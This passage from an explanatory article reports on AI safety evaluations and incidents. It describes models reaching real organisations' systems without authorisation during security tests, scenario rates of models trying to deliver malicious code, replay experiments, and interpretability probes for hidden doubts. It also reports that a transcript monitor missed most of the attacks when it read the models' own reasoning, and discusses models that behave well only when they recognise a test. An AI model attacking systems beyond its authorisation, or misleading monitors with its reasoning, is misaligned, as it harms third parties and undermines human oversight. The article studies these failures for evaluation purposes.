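Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

Those last two models have the same score, but their written reasoning suggests different grounds for it. When they held back, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If these statements reflect what stopped them, removing the obstacles would make GPT-5.5 more dangerous but change Opus 5.5 little. An evaluator could test this with scenarios in which an attack is easier. The existing runs already show a difference that the score omits, since GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared an attack that it didn't deliver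 and Opus 5.5 never got that far.

### Similar conduct by three models

Also in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The company first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in depth, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

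The conduct was similar in each case, but replays with edited transcripts suggest that it had different grounds.

| Model | What it said about its target | Change made in the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Hints that the internet was real | It said more often that the target might be real, but acted about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route |
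| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It stopped in 100% of replays instead of 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A notice forbidding access | It acted against the target in 23% of replays |

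Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, so a belief that the target was simulated can't explain what it did. Its conduct depended on whether it thought the attack was authorised. The research model's target had shut down partway through the test, and in the replays the model always abandoned the task soon afterwards if its instructions gave it a permitted way to do so. A developer who assumed that all three models had made the same mistake might provide clearer evidence that targets are real, which would not help with Opus 4.7.

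Mythos 5 is the hardest of the three to explain. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic regards this as evidence of bias. But the original model, unlike the copies, had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. If this made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and the model then received a result four times as likely to appear on a real system as in a simulation, the odds would still be about 25 to 1 in favour of a simulation. The model could then reasonably read that one result as simulated.

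Several independent results of this kind would change the verdict, and four would bring the odds to 256 to 99 in favour of the real internet. But Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge a possible effect on real systems as signs of the real internet accumulated. It did so in about 88 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions soon after settling on its plan, then in about 15 per cent, and later in almost none. That decline is better evidence of bias than the comparison with fresh copies.

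A model can always maintain the hypothesis that it is in a simulation by assuming a more elaborate simulation. The internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. No query could have refuted this, because a perfect replica would answer every query exactly as the real internet would. There was still good reason to reject the hypothesis, since anyone was unlikely to have built such a replica for a security test.

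Another explanation for the attacks is that a model tends to continue with whatever it is already doing. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This may help to reconcile the two investigations, because Anthropic's plain statement about the public internet came immediately before the model's next action, while AISI placed its corrections in a summary and let the model run for up to 50 turns.

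### Measurements inside the models

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into a paragraph of text. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly described its environment as simulated, the tool's text indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It detected activations associated with words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar sentences that did not.

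This evidence is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. The first tool's output can include fabricated details, and the phrase "building a justification for continuing" may only refer to the argument the model was openly writing at the time. Both tools only record activations, so even an accurate reading would not show that the hidden doubt affected what the model did.

The replays were more informative in these cases, although they used only inputs and outputs. But some start after the model has begun to misbehave, so it may partly be continuing what it was doing, and in the longer ones another program simulates the results of the model's actions.

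The company also tested whether an AI monitor that reads transcripts would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it had the full transcripts, and about half when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results. The reasoning had led the monitor to classify the actions as if nothing real was at stake, although in principle a fuller record of outputs can only make it easier to distinguish models.

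### Whether good conduct depends on recognising a test

Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 scenarios. Either better alignment or a better ability to recognise alignment tests could explain this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in such a test in 2 per cent of its runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes this situation, where a model's conduct may depend on signs of testing.

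A model may be more likely to attack if it concludes that its environment is simulated, but less likely if it concludes that its alignment is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, always after stating that the environment was fake. In AISI's scenarios, the same models tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent and 0.3 per cent of runs respectively. The figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and its automated tester tried to provoke them. They do show that a rate from one set of scenarios is weak evidence of a model's disposition in others.

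How often a model mentions a test is also an imperfect measure of how often it recognises one. Anthropic notes that models don't always write down everything that influences them, and cites evaluations in Mythos 5's system card, which describes the model's testing. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise had been for, 45 per cent of its answers identified a test of alignment, though the question itself may have prompted the idea.

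An internal intervention could provide more direct evidence. Researchers would look for a pattern of activations that accompanies the recognition of a test, suppress it, and rerun the same scenarios. If misconduct rose, the earlier good conduct probably depended on that recognition. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues on steering models that recognise evaluations to act as they would in real use. Researchers would need to compare the result with the effects of other changes of the same size, because any large disturbance to the activations might make a model behave worse. A null result would also be ambiguous, since they might have suppressed the wrong pattern.

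Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. The incidents support this advice, because Mythos 5 and the internal research model produced such descriptions while attacking real systems.

### What outside investigators could inspect

AISI's investigators could read the full written reasoning of every model they studied, and a few investigators worked with unredacted transcripts of the incident. But the team had no detailed information about how the companies had trained the models, so its main explanation, that training had favoured finishing tasks over respecting limits, rests on indirect evidence.

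Anthropic compared versions of Mythos 5 from different stages of training, which required access to the training process. It had removed some exercises designed to teach appropriate limits from the final version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, the released model averaged 4.1, while a version trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged 2.8. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake, but it has not found a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

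Anthropic has also asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents. Their initial agreement, announced in September 2026, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with METR. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention access to weights or activations. Under these terms, METR can question the researchers who made the internal measurements, but it may not be able to repeat those measurements.
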